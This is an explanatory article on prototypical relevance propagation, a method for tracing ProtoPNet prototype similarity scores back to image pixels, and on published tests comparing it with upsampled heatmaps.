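# Prototypical relevance propagation: the work of Michael Kampffmeyer and colleagues on explaining prototype networks

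## How ProtoPNet explains an image, and why its heatmaps can mislead

Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) is a method for finding the pixels that influence a prototype network's output. A prototype network is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with examples kept from training. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, explains its output by highlighting the part of the picture that matched in each comparison. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) argued that these highlights are too coarse and can fall on the wrong part of the image, and they proposed PRP as a replacement.

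Srishti Gautam is the paper's first author, and Michael Kampffmeyer, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, is its last. Their co-authors are Marina Höhne, Stine Hansen and Robert Jenssen. The preprint dates from August 2021. *Pattern Recognition* published the peer-reviewed version, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), online on 12 November 2022 and in volume 136, dated 2023.

### From image to class score

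Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They wanted a classifier that reasons roughly like a birdwatcher, who sees that a bird's head looks like a clay colored sparrow's and concludes that the bird is probably that species.

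The image first passes through a convolutional backbone, the stack of filtering layers from a standard image network such as VGG or ResNet. The backbone turns a 224×224-pixel image into a 7×7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encodes what the image contains around that place. A prototype is a list of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000 on the bird data.

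The next layer measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 cells, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the fraction finite when the match is perfect. Gautam and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which gives a similarity of about 9.2 for a perfect match and about 0.7 for a distance of 1. The similarity approaches zero as the distance grows further. The 49 similarities for one prototype form its activation map.

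The network keeps only the largest of that map's 49 values as the similarity score. A final linear layer multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the products for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species and 4.392 against a wing prototype, and both scores counted toward the woodpecker total.

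### Training, and what it promises

Training cycles through three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final layer's weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The training objective adds two terms to the classification error. A cluster term pulls at least one cell of every training image close to some prototype of the image's own class, and a separation term pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other classes.

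So far, each prototype is a point in an abstract space and need not correspond to anything in a photograph. The next step, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell from any training image of its class. Chen and colleagues proved that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it cannot overturn a correct prediction made by a wide enough margin.

The last stage readjusts only the final layer, shrinking the −0.5 weights toward zero so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not resemble species B".

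Each class total therefore breaks down into similarities between patches of the new image and known patches of training images, which is what the paper's title means by "this looks like that". Chen and colleagues contrasted their design with post hoc explanation, where a separate method explains a finished network. They wrote that ProtoPNet's explanations "are actually used during classification". Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same backbones without prototypes.

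That claim is true of the similarity scores. The highlighted pictures are a different matter, because the network computes its prediction without them.

### Drawing the heatmap

To show where a match lies, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7×7 activation map to the size of the photograph and overlay it as a heatmap. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 percent of values. They do this for both the new image and the training image the prototype comes from, so the viewer can compare the two marked regions.

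The stretching is interpolation, which Gautam and colleagues describe as bilinear and others as bicubic. Either kind fills in values between neighboring cells without adding information about the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) warns that the smooth result leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated a value for every pixel. Gautam and colleagues point out that the heatmap also displays all 49 positions, although only the position with the largest value contributed to the prediction.

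Gautam and colleagues raise two objections to these upsampled heatmaps. The first is that they are coarse. For a 224×224-pixel image, the heatmap is upsampled from a grid of only 49 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels. If a bird's eye and the base of its beak fall in the same cell, the heatmap cannot separate them.

Their other objection is that the heatmap can highlight the wrong place. Each convolutional layer mixes a position with its neighbors, so after many layers a single cell depends on a region of the image, its receptive field, far larger than the square the heatmap assigns to it. According to Carmichael and colleagues, most of the backbones in ProtoPNet-type models have an average receptive field of 100 percent, meaning that every cell depends on every pixel. The lowest figure they found was about 70 percent, for VGG19.

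They also argue against trusting position at all. Suppose an engineer swapped the rows and columns of the 7×7 grid just before the prototype layer. The grid would no longer match the image spatially, but the similarity scores and the prediction would stay the same, because taking a maximum ignores position. Only the heatmaps would change, each one flipped about its diagonal. So nothing in the classification step forces a cell to describe the part of the image it sits over.

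The figure of 100 percent overstates the problem, though, because it counts every pixel that could have any influence, however faint. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a unit's output changes with a small change in each input pixel. They called the region where the effect is not negligible the effective receptive field. Pixels near the center reach the output along many more paths than pixels at the edge, and the influence falls away from the center roughly as a Gaussian curve. The full receptive field widens in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective field widens only with the square root of that number.

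Gautam and colleagues state their objection in terms of the effective field, which they say "tends to cover large parts of the image". The work of Luo and colleagues doesn't settle how large this field is for any given trained network, so it has to be measured.

### The horse and the watermark

Gautam and colleagues' main example is a photograph from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. It shows a horse galloping on grass, with a watermark in the lower left corner. ProtoPNet took one of its ten horse prototypes from this photograph, and the heatmap for that prototype marks that corner. Because the corner contains both grass and text, a viewer cannot tell from the heatmap whether the grass, the text or both produced the match. The PRP map, which traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, marks parts of the text. On a second horse photograph, the heatmap spreads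 across the whole image, while the PRP map again concentrates on the watermark.

The difference matters because a watermark has nothing to do with horses. Researchers call such a feature a Clever Hans artifact, meaning an unintended feature that correlates with a class in the training data and that the model uses. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

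The watermark example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which reported a previously unnoticed source tag on about one fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC. An older type of classifier, based on hand-designed image statistics called Fisher vectors, depended on the tag. Removing the tag from horse images sharply weakened the classifier's decision, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. But removing the tag hardly affected a deep network fine-tuned on the same collection. A watermark in the data therefore doesn't prove that a particular model uses it, and neither does a heatmap that happens to cover the watermark's corner.

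Gautam and colleagues also study backdoor artifacts, which are planted deliberately. An attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives those images a false label, so that the trained model later assigns that label to images containing the trigger. Their example is a set of stop signs that carry a post-it note and the label "speed limit". A self-driving car trained on them may treat a real stop sign with a post-it as a speed limit sign. Clever Hans artifacts, by contrast, occur in correctly labelled images and involve no intent to harm.

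That the heatmap is coarse, that it is misplaced, and that the model is wrong are three separate claims. Coarseness follows from the arithmetic of the grid and needs no experiment. A heatmap is misplaced if the pixels that moved the score lie outside the highlighted area. The galloping horse does not show this, because the heatmap and the PRP map both highlight the bottom of the picture. The third claim is about the classifier, and the heatmap's accuracy doesn't settle it. If a model relied on watermarks, a flawless heatmap would show the watermark, while a model that correctly uses the horse's head could still have a badly misplaced heatmap. Cutting and pasting the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, tests the model directly, whereas comparing two maps does not.

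### Changing only the pixels outside the box

The claim about misplacement got its own test from Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, a preprint that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024. Their reasoning is simple: if the highlighted area really contains the evidence for a match, changes elsewhere should leave the match alone. They stretch the activation map to image size, mark the top 10 percent of pixels, and define spatial misalignment as the largest change in the map that anyone could cause by altering the remaining pixels:

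Δ = max ‖ sim(p, f(x)) − sim(p, f(x̄)) ‖

Here p is the prototype, f is the backbone, x is the original image, and x̄ is any version of x changed only outside the marked area. A value of zero means perfect alignment.

Sacha and colleagues can't try every possible change, so they search for a damaging one. For each test image, they take the prototype with the highest activation and draw its box. They then use projected gradient descent, a standard way to build adversarial images, to adjust the pixels outside the box step by step to lower the prototype's activation. Finally, they measure how far the activation has fallen and how far the box has moved, which they express as one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes.

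They applied this to several prototype networks, including TesNet, a later design that computes similarity by projecting a patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. The results below are for the bird photographs with a ResNet-34 backbone and are averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Fall in activation | Change of location | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
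|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet with alignment loss and masking | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet with masking only | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its activation although nothing inside the box had changed, which confirms the objection that the box does not contain all the evidence. But the heatmap is far from arbitrary, since about three quarters of the activation survived a deliberate attack and the old and new boxes still overlapped by 76 percent on average. The attack is also close to a worst case, because it pushes many faint influences in the same direction, which ordinary variation between photographs would seldom do.

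The accuracy columns are harder to interpret because the area outside one prototype's box includes parts of the bird that other prototypes correctly match. Damaging those parts can lower the class total even if every heatmap is perfectly placed.

TesNet's activation fell by only 3.4 percent, even though it had the same backbone as ProtoPNet and therefore the same theoretical receptive field. The size of the receptive field cannot fully explain the difference between them. TesNet stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms, so they suspected that its similarity function was responsible. But some of the gap may come from the scale of the scores. ProtoPNet's logarithm is steep near a perfect match, so the similarity drops by about 15 percent if d² rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The location measure depends less directly on that scale, and the two models are closer on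 it, at 24 and 16 percent.

The size of the drop also depends on the backbone and the data. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation fell by 7.0 percent. On Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, it fell by 28.4 percent with the default backbone.

Sacha and colleagues' remedy adds an alignment loss and image masking to training. The alignment loss passes each image through the network a second time, with everything outside the highlighted area set to zero, and penalizes any difference between the two activation maps. The masking covers one to six random rectangles with gray or noise in about half of the training images. Together these reduced ProtoPNet's fall in activation to 1.7 percent without lowering ordinary accuracy, though the second pass made training about 40 percent longer. Masking alone cut the fall to 5.0 percent on birds but did nothing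 on cars, where the figure stayed at 28.3 percent until they added the alignment loss.

Carmichael and colleagues instead draw each similarity over the exact receptive field of its cell, and they cut the backbone off at a shallower layer to keep that field small. This lowers accuracy somewhat. Their network reached 75.3 percent on the birds with fields averaging about a tenth of the image, compared with 80.1 percent with fields covering about 70 percent of it.

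Both remedies mean training a new network. PRP leaves the trained ProtoPNet as it is and replaces only the step that draws the picture.

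## How prototypical relevance propagation works

PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for explaining ordinary image classifiers. LRP takes one output of a trained network, such as the score for "horse", and divides it among the units that fed that output. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. The share that a unit or pixel receives is its relevance.

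### The basic rule

Suppose unit i feeds unit j in the next layer. Its contribution z_ij is its own signal multiplied by the weight of the connection, and z_j is the sum of all the contributions to j. If j holds relevance R_j, then i receives

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

and adds this to whatever it receives from the other units it feeds. The fractions for each unit j sum to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is LRP's conservation property, and it means that the pixel values in a finished map add up to the score, apart from small numerical corrections.

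If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the rule gives them relevances of 3 and −1, which sum to 2. The negative relevance means the second input lowered the unit's activation. But if the contributions were 3 and −2.99, the denominator would be 0.01 and the relevances would be very large. LRP therefore has variants of the rule, including the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator, and the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

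### From one score to the pixels

PRP begins with a single prototype's similarity score, s, and treats all of it as relevance. That score is the largest of the 49 values in the activation map, so PRP hands everything to the cell it came from:

R(cell) = s if the cell holds the maximum, and 0 otherwise

Neither the classification nor the map uses the other 48 cells, even one that matched almost as well. So when two cells are nearly tied, a slight change to the photograph can move the map's starting point to another part of the image.

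The next step is the new one. The backbone's output at the winning cell is a list of numbers, or channels, of which Gautam and colleagues used 128. The prototype layer compares these with the prototype by measuring a distance. A distance is not a weighted sum, so the basic rule does not fit, and they wrote a rule of their own. For each channel c they take the squared difference d_c² between the cell and the prototype and turn it into a weight:

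γ_c = 1 / (d_c² + ε)

R_c = γ_c / (γ_1 + … + γ_128 + ε) × R(cell)

The constant ε is 0.0001, as in the similarity formula. A channel gets more relevance the closer the cell's value in that channel is to the prototype's.

In an example with three channels, the squared differences are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.005. They add up to 0.01, which gives a similarity score of log(1.01 / 0.0101), or about 4.61. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a fourth channel on which the cell and the prototype have the same value.

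| Channel | Squared difference | Weight | Relevance with three channels | Relevance with four channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 909 | 3.10 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 244 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 196 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 10,000 | – | 4.06 |

The fourth channel leaves the distance and the score unchanged, yet it receives about 88 percent of the relevance. It would receive the same share even if its value were zero in both the cell and the prototype, meaning that neither contained whatever the channel detects. This makes some sense, because a shared absence helps keep the distance small. But an absence has no location in the photograph, and PRP must still assign those 4.06 units of relevance to some pixels. This follows from the formula and is not a published finding, and only measurements on trained networks could establish how much it affects real maps.

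Projection makes a prototype identical to one cell of the photograph it comes from. For that photograph, all 128 differences are therefore zero, and the formula gives each channel an equal share of the score of 9.2, or about 0.07. The resulting map depends on which cell the prototype occupies and on how the backbone processed the photograph, but not on which channels are active.

From the cell, PRP carries the relevance down through the convolutional layers with the αβ-rule:

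R(i←j) = (α × z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β × z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) × R_j

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative contributions. Gautam and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0, which removes the second term. In the earlier example, the input that contributed 3 now receives both units of relevance, and the input that contributed −1 receives none.

The last step, from the first layer to the pixels, needs a different rule because pixel values have a fixed range, and a dark pixel can matter as much as a bright one. Here PRP uses the z^B-rule, in which l and h are the smallest and largest possible pixel values and w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a weight:

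R(i←j) = (z_ij − l × w⁺_ij − h × w⁻_ij) / (sum of the same expression over all pixels i) × R_j

The numerator measures how far the pixel lies above the minimum if the weight is positive, or below the maximum if the weight is negative. Each pixel therefore gets credit according to its distance from the value that would have contributed least to the unit.

Every step divides a positive amount into portions that are positive or zero, so a PRP map has no negative values. It can show what supported a match but not what weakened it.

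Gautam and colleagues reported that one backward pass takes 0.71 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for upsampling. They called the extra time negligible because nobody needs the maps until training is over. That is fair for a few images, but at one pass per prototype, maps for all 2,000 prototypes of the bird network would take about 24 minutes for a single photograph.

### What a PRP map explains

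A PRP map explains one prototype's score at its best-matching position in one image. It does not explain why the network chose a class, because that depends on all the prototypes' scores and on the weights of the final layer. A prototype with a striking map may have had little effect on the result. To map the class decision, Gautam and colleagues started from the class score, propagated it back through the final layer with the ε-rule, and added up the relevance from all the prototypes.

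The map also shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. If it marks a bird's wing, the match could rest on the wing's color, outline or feather texture. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, write that a saliency map (any map of important pixels) "is not an explanation by itself" but material for building one. To identify the visual properties, they point to a different kind of test by Meike Nauta and colleagues, who altered the hue, shape, texture, saturation or contrast of a whole image and recorded how each prototype's score changed.

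A PRP map can mark several separate regions, although it starts from a single cell. That cell depends on a large part of the photograph, and PRP traces the contributions back to their sources. Upsampling the cell alone would produce one connected patch. In one of Gautam and colleagues' examples, a stop sign has a yellow square stuck on it, and the map for one prototype marks both the square and the letters "ST".

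### A post-hoc method in a self-explaining network

Adding LRP to ProtoPNet seems to defeat the purpose of building ProtoPNet. Cynthia Rudin, who co-developed the network, argued in 2019 against explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. She reasoned that a separate explanation can only approximate the model, since one that matched its computation exactly would be the model and make the original unnecessary. She also objected that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She advocated building models that people can understand directly.

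Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that when a post-hoc explanation looks odd, an observer can't tell whether the method is faulty or the model is behaving unexpectedly. If a PRP map marks a watermark, the network may be using the watermark, or the map may be wrong.

Gautam and colleagues answer that PRP improves the pictures "while keeping the self-explainability intact". PRP leaves the prototypes and the decision rule unchanged, and they note that upsampling, like PRP, was never part of the network's training.

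This is a good answer for the decision rule, but the map is still open to Rudin's objection. Upsampling is crude, but anyone can see what it does. PRP depends on a series of choices about how to divide relevance, and those choices play no part in how the network classifies an image. So users have to rely on tests to decide whether to trust the map, as with any other post-hoc method.

Xu-Darme and colleagues doubt that ProtoPNet was very self-explanatory to begin with. It assumes that patches with similar channel values also look similar to people, which they caution may not always be true. In their view, basing decisions on distances between sets of channel values is not enough to make a network explainable by design.

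### Do the rules lose track of the prototype?

A more technical criticism comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019). *When Explanations Lie* showed that the setting α = 1, β = 0 tends to lose information about where the relevance came from. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers, which brings different starting vectors closer in direction. After many layers they all point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in overall size, which software usually removes by rescaling the map for display.

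They checked this by propagating pairs of random relevance values back from a late layer and measuring how similar the two results were in earlier layers, with 1 meaning identical in direction. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for this rule was above 0.999999. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same for a photograph containing both animals.

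They also tested the composite scheme that PRP borrows, which applies the basic rule in a classifier's final dense layers and the αβ-rule in its convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps changed when they randomized the network's weights, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in coarse patches, while the fine detail remained. On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem at all.

Sixt and Landgraf then examined Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory used to derive the z^B-rule and justify the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The theory explains each layer by comparing its input with a reference point, and the choice of reference point determines the rule. They proved that the theory restricts this choice so little that it could justify almost any map. In a small test network, every rule they tried produced some reference points outside the region where the theory's approximation is valid.

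Researchers who work on LRP have disputed how much this matters. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, objected that tests with random weights or random relevance do not directly assess an explanation of a real prediction. They added that an image classifier detects all the important features in a picture whatever class it chooses, so similar maps for different classes are to be expected. They proposed testing explanations on questions about particular objects in computer-generated scenes, where the relevant pixels are known. In a later version of that work, the α = 1, β = 0 rule picked out the right objects well, and they suggested that the forgetting might dominate only in extremely deep networks.

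Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with 1,000 maps. The map changed when they changed the question, but not when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. They traced the good results to the network's design, which feeds the question in just above the convolutional layers and trains the two parts together. The map could therefore highlight the right object without reflecting the layers that chose the answer.

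Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's developers, defended the method on other grounds in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that several LRP variants did much better than gradient-based methods at identifying regions that lower the model's output when blurred. They also proved that meaningless noise scores very well on randomization tests, because it is different every time. And if the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, changing the higher layers cannot make that part relevant. These are good reasons not to rank methods by such tests. But Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's parameters do, and their reply does not refute the mathematics of the α = 1, β = 0 rule.

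Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a way to reconcile the findings by arguing that these maps show the input information a network uses and do not score each pixel's importance. They proved that rules of this kind roughly reproduce the input image for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units. A crisp outline of a bird is therefore weak evidence that a map is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as the typical risk of methods that modify the backward pass, though its example is guided backpropagation, a relative of LRP.

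Sixt, Granz and Landgraf wrote before PRP existed. The 2022 papers by Sixt and Landgraf and by Binder and colleagues came after PRP but did not test it. PRP avoids part of the problem because it starts from one cell instead of the whole grid, so prototypes that match in different places can still get different maps. From that cell until the first layer, however, it uses the α = 1, β = 0 rule. If this rule erased all information about how relevance was divided among the cell's 128 channels, two prototypes that matched best in the same cell would get the same map. Gautam and colleagues show maps that vary between prototypes on the same photograph, but the maps could differ only because the prototypes matched best in different cells. A direct test would keep the cell fixed, shuffle the relevance among its channels, and see whether the map changes.

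## Do the maps show what a prototype responds to?

The arguments over LRP's rules show what could go wrong with a PRP map, but not how often it does. A more direct check is to change the pixels that a map marks and measure how the prototype's similarity score changes. A map is faithful to the extent that it marks the pixels that affect the score.

### Restoring pixels to a random image

Gautam and colleagues tested faithfulness on a ProtoPNet trained to recognize traffic signs filmed from a moving car. They had pasted a yellow square, resembling a post-it note, onto half of the stop signs in the training data. They picked 50 clean stop-sign images at random and, for every stop-sign prototype, ranked each image's pixels twice, once by the PRP map and once by the upsampled heatmap. Then they started from a random image, copied in the real pixels from the top of the ranking down, and recorded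 the similarity score as the picture filled in. The score should climb sooner with the more faithful map, because that map ranks the influential pixels first.

PRP's curve rose faster than the heatmap's, both on the clean images and on copies with the yellow square added. The same happened when the curves tracked the stop-sign class score instead of the similarity scores.

Two of the ten prototypes scored highly even on random noise. Gautam and colleagues concluded that these two had learned nothing specific and left them out when interpreting the network. A PRP map alone would not have revealed this problem, because PRP divides the whole similarity score among the pixels. It will mark some part of a stop sign as the source of the score even if random noise would score just as high.

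This is thin evidence for PRP, since it consists of averaged curves for one class in one network. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the heatmap, because some of the heatmap's high-ranking pixels may belong to cells other than the winning one, and those cells had no effect on the score. Part of PRP's lead could therefore come from starting at the right cell rather than from tracing the score back through the backbone. It would be fairer to compare PRP with a map made by upsampling the winning cell alone.

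### Deleting pixels from birds and cars

Xu-Darme and colleagues included this rival in a larger test of two networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree compares an image with one prototype at each fork of a decision tree. It sets every cell except the best match to zero before upsampling, so its heatmap starts from the same cell as a PRP map.

They also tried SmoothGrad, a general-purpose method that measures how sensitive a score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. They used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel values. For PRP, they ran the original code.

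Their test removes pixels instead of restoring them. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1 percent of the image and recorded how much of the similarity score remained at the original cell. They stopped at 2 percent (about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell in a 7×7 grid) because a network can behave erratically on images unlike anything in its training data.

The average surviving share is the map's result. A value of 1 means that the deletions made no difference, and lower values mean a more faithful map. A shorter version of the work, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, adds randomly generated maps as a baseline. These are its results for test images:

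| Network, backbone and data | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

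PRP beat upsampling in every row and SmoothGrad in every row but the first. The ranking was the same on the training images that the prototypes came from.

ProtoTree's heatmaps did little better than random ones, even though they start from the winning cell. The choice of cell therefore can't explain PRP's lead there, so tracing the score through the backbone must add information. The lead is much smaller for ProtoPNet on birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues suspect cropping is the reason, since even an inaccurate heatmap is likely to land on a bird that fills the frame. Results also varied a lot between images, with standard deviations for PRP between 0.19 and 0.34, so the method that is better on average may not be better for a particular photograph.

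The same experiment gives an estimate of the effective receptive field. Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10 percent of the image, following PRP's ranking, and looked for the point where less than a fifth of the similarity remained. ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 reached that point before 2 percent of the image had been deleted. ProtoTree, and ProtoPNet with VGG19, reached it at around 7 percent.

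These areas are far smaller than Gautam and colleagues suggested. But the deletions only show how few pixels must be removed to break a match, and the remaining pixels may still contribute. The theoretical receptive field is a poor guide to the size of these areas, since VGG19 has a narrower one than ResNet-50 but breaking its matches took a larger deletion.

### When the heatmap invents a bias

In the horse example, the coarse heatmap made it hard to see that the match might depend on a watermark. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that heatmaps can also suggest a bias the network doesn't have.

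The bird photographs come with outlines of the birds, so they could check how many prototypes seemed to match the background. They took the top 2 percent of pixels in each map and counted the prototype as background if less than 5 percent of those pixels fell on the bird. By this measure, upsampling put 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes on the background, and PRP put 0.5 percent there, a single prototype. For the matching patches in test images, the figures were 51.9 and 0.5 percent. In one case the upsampled heatmaps showed two patches of tree branches, as if the network were comparing branches, while the PRP maps also included the birds.

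An engineer who trusted the heatmaps might discard a sound model. But the low figure for PRP doesn't prove that its maps are right. A method that outlined the most prominent object in any photograph would also get a low figure, whichever parts of the image the network was using, and some critics suspect that PRP's main rule does something similar.

Two other results count against that suspicion. Deleting the pixels that PRP marked lowered ProtoTree's scores more than deleting those that the other methods marked. And PRP doesn't always mark the bird: it put 10 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the background with VGG19, but only 1.3 percent with ResNet-50. SmoothGrad put even fewer there with ResNet-50, 1.0 percent, but PRP did better on the deletion test, so a low background count can't replace a measure of faithfulness.

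### The place of a match and the reason for it

A map can be faithful and still leave people unsure what a prototype means. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues reimplemented PRP from its published description and applied it to a ProtoPNet trained on birds. For a western grebe, ProtoPNet's heatmap vaguely covered the body or tail, while PRP highlighted the edges of the upper body, which they found reassuring. For a red-breasted merganser, ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head, but PRP marked the beak. They concluded that PRP "does not conclusively contribute to better interpretability".

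The merganser is a weak example against PRP, because the only evidence that the prototype represents the back of the head is ProtoPNet's own box. The prototype may respond to the beak, in which case the box is wrong and the PRP map is right. The network also used VGG19, and in tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues, PRP's lead over upsampling was smallest on that backbone. Blacking out the beak in one copy of the photograph and the back of the head in another would show which matters more to the prototype's response.

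Their broader criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that PRP usually marks nearby edges without showing which property of an edge produced the match.

They also ran a study with 15 people, using everyday classes such as snowmobiles so that participants didn't need to know about birds. Participants guessed the class from its prototypes 98 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and 55 percent for ProtoTree. They rated only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's individual prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's as fully useful for recognizing the class. The study didn't include PRP maps, so it doesn't show whether PRP would have helped.

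Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to identify the reason for a match separately from its place. Theirs is the test mentioned earlier, which alters one visual property of an image at a time. To disturb the shapes, for instance, they bent the image in waves. They rated each property by the drop in the prototype's similarity score, always at the same cell:

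importance = score on the original − score on the altered image

If the score barely drops when the hue changes, the match doesn't depend much on hue. To describe a prototype in general, they averaged the drops in score over all the training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well. Suppose that changing the hue lowers the score by 3 in an image that scored 6, and by nothing in an image that scored 1. The plain average is 1.5, but the weighted average is (3 × 6 + 0 × 1) / 7, or about 2.6. The weighting keeps images that match the prototype poorly from making hue look unimportant.

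One of their prototypes is a green patch from a spotted catbird. Its matches included a patch of a different color from another species, although a person would probably expect it to match other green patches. The importance scores showed that texture, contrast and shape produced this match and that hue did not matter, which even a precise heatmap or PRP map could not have shown.

Their method has the opposite limitation. It alters the whole image, so a drop in the score could come from changes to the bird or to its surroundings. The changes also overlap, since bending an image to change its shapes also disturbs its texture. Applying the changes only to the pixels that a PRP map marks would combine the two methods.

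### Using PRP to judge other networks

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet with two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and PIPNet treats each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. They chose PRP to visualize all three, citing the results of Xu-Darme and colleagues.

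Only some of their measurements depend on that choice. PRP maps enter into two groups:

- **Completeness:** six measures of how much the similarity scores, activation maps and PRP maps change when noise is added outside the area that PRP marks.
- **Complexity:** four measures of how the marked area overlaps with the bird, the background and labeled body parts.

Their measures of accuracy, stability under image changes, differences between prototypes, and model size do not use maps. They ran the completeness tests only on the bird photographs because PRP is slow. They also ran the complexity tests only on the bird photographs, because the other datasets had no suitable outlines and part labels.

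The completeness results were mixed, with the maps most reliable on PIPNet, less so on ProtoPNet and least on ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues concluded that methods like PRP work better when a network keeps different visual features separate. But PIPNet was also the most stable network when they altered whole images without maps, so noise outside the marked area might have disturbed it less even if the maps had been wrong. They also didn't repeat the test with upsampling, so the results can't show whether PRP was the better choice.

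Any error in PRP carries over into Kampffmeyer and colleagues' judgments about the networks. For instance, they report that a marked area covers about a tenth of the bird on average, and that prototypes in all three networks rarely stick to a single body part. If PRP tends to mark edges regardless of what a prototype has learned, the maps could cause some of that inconsistency.

### Alternatives to a better heatmap

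Kampffmeyer's group went on to design new networks. In 2022 Gautam, Kampffmeyer and five co-authors published ProtoVAE, which Schlinge and colleagues list among the models that combine prototypes with an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. Because it can turn a code back into a picture, it offers a way to display a prototype without stretching a grid over a photograph.

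Vision transformers make it even harder to tell which part of an image a prototype responds to. These networks divide an image into patches and mix information across all of them, so the numbers stored for a bird's wing may describe its head or the sky. PRP's published rules cover convolutional layers, and it would need new rules for the mixing between patches. Schlinge and colleagues left transformers out of their comparison partly for lack of working visualization methods.

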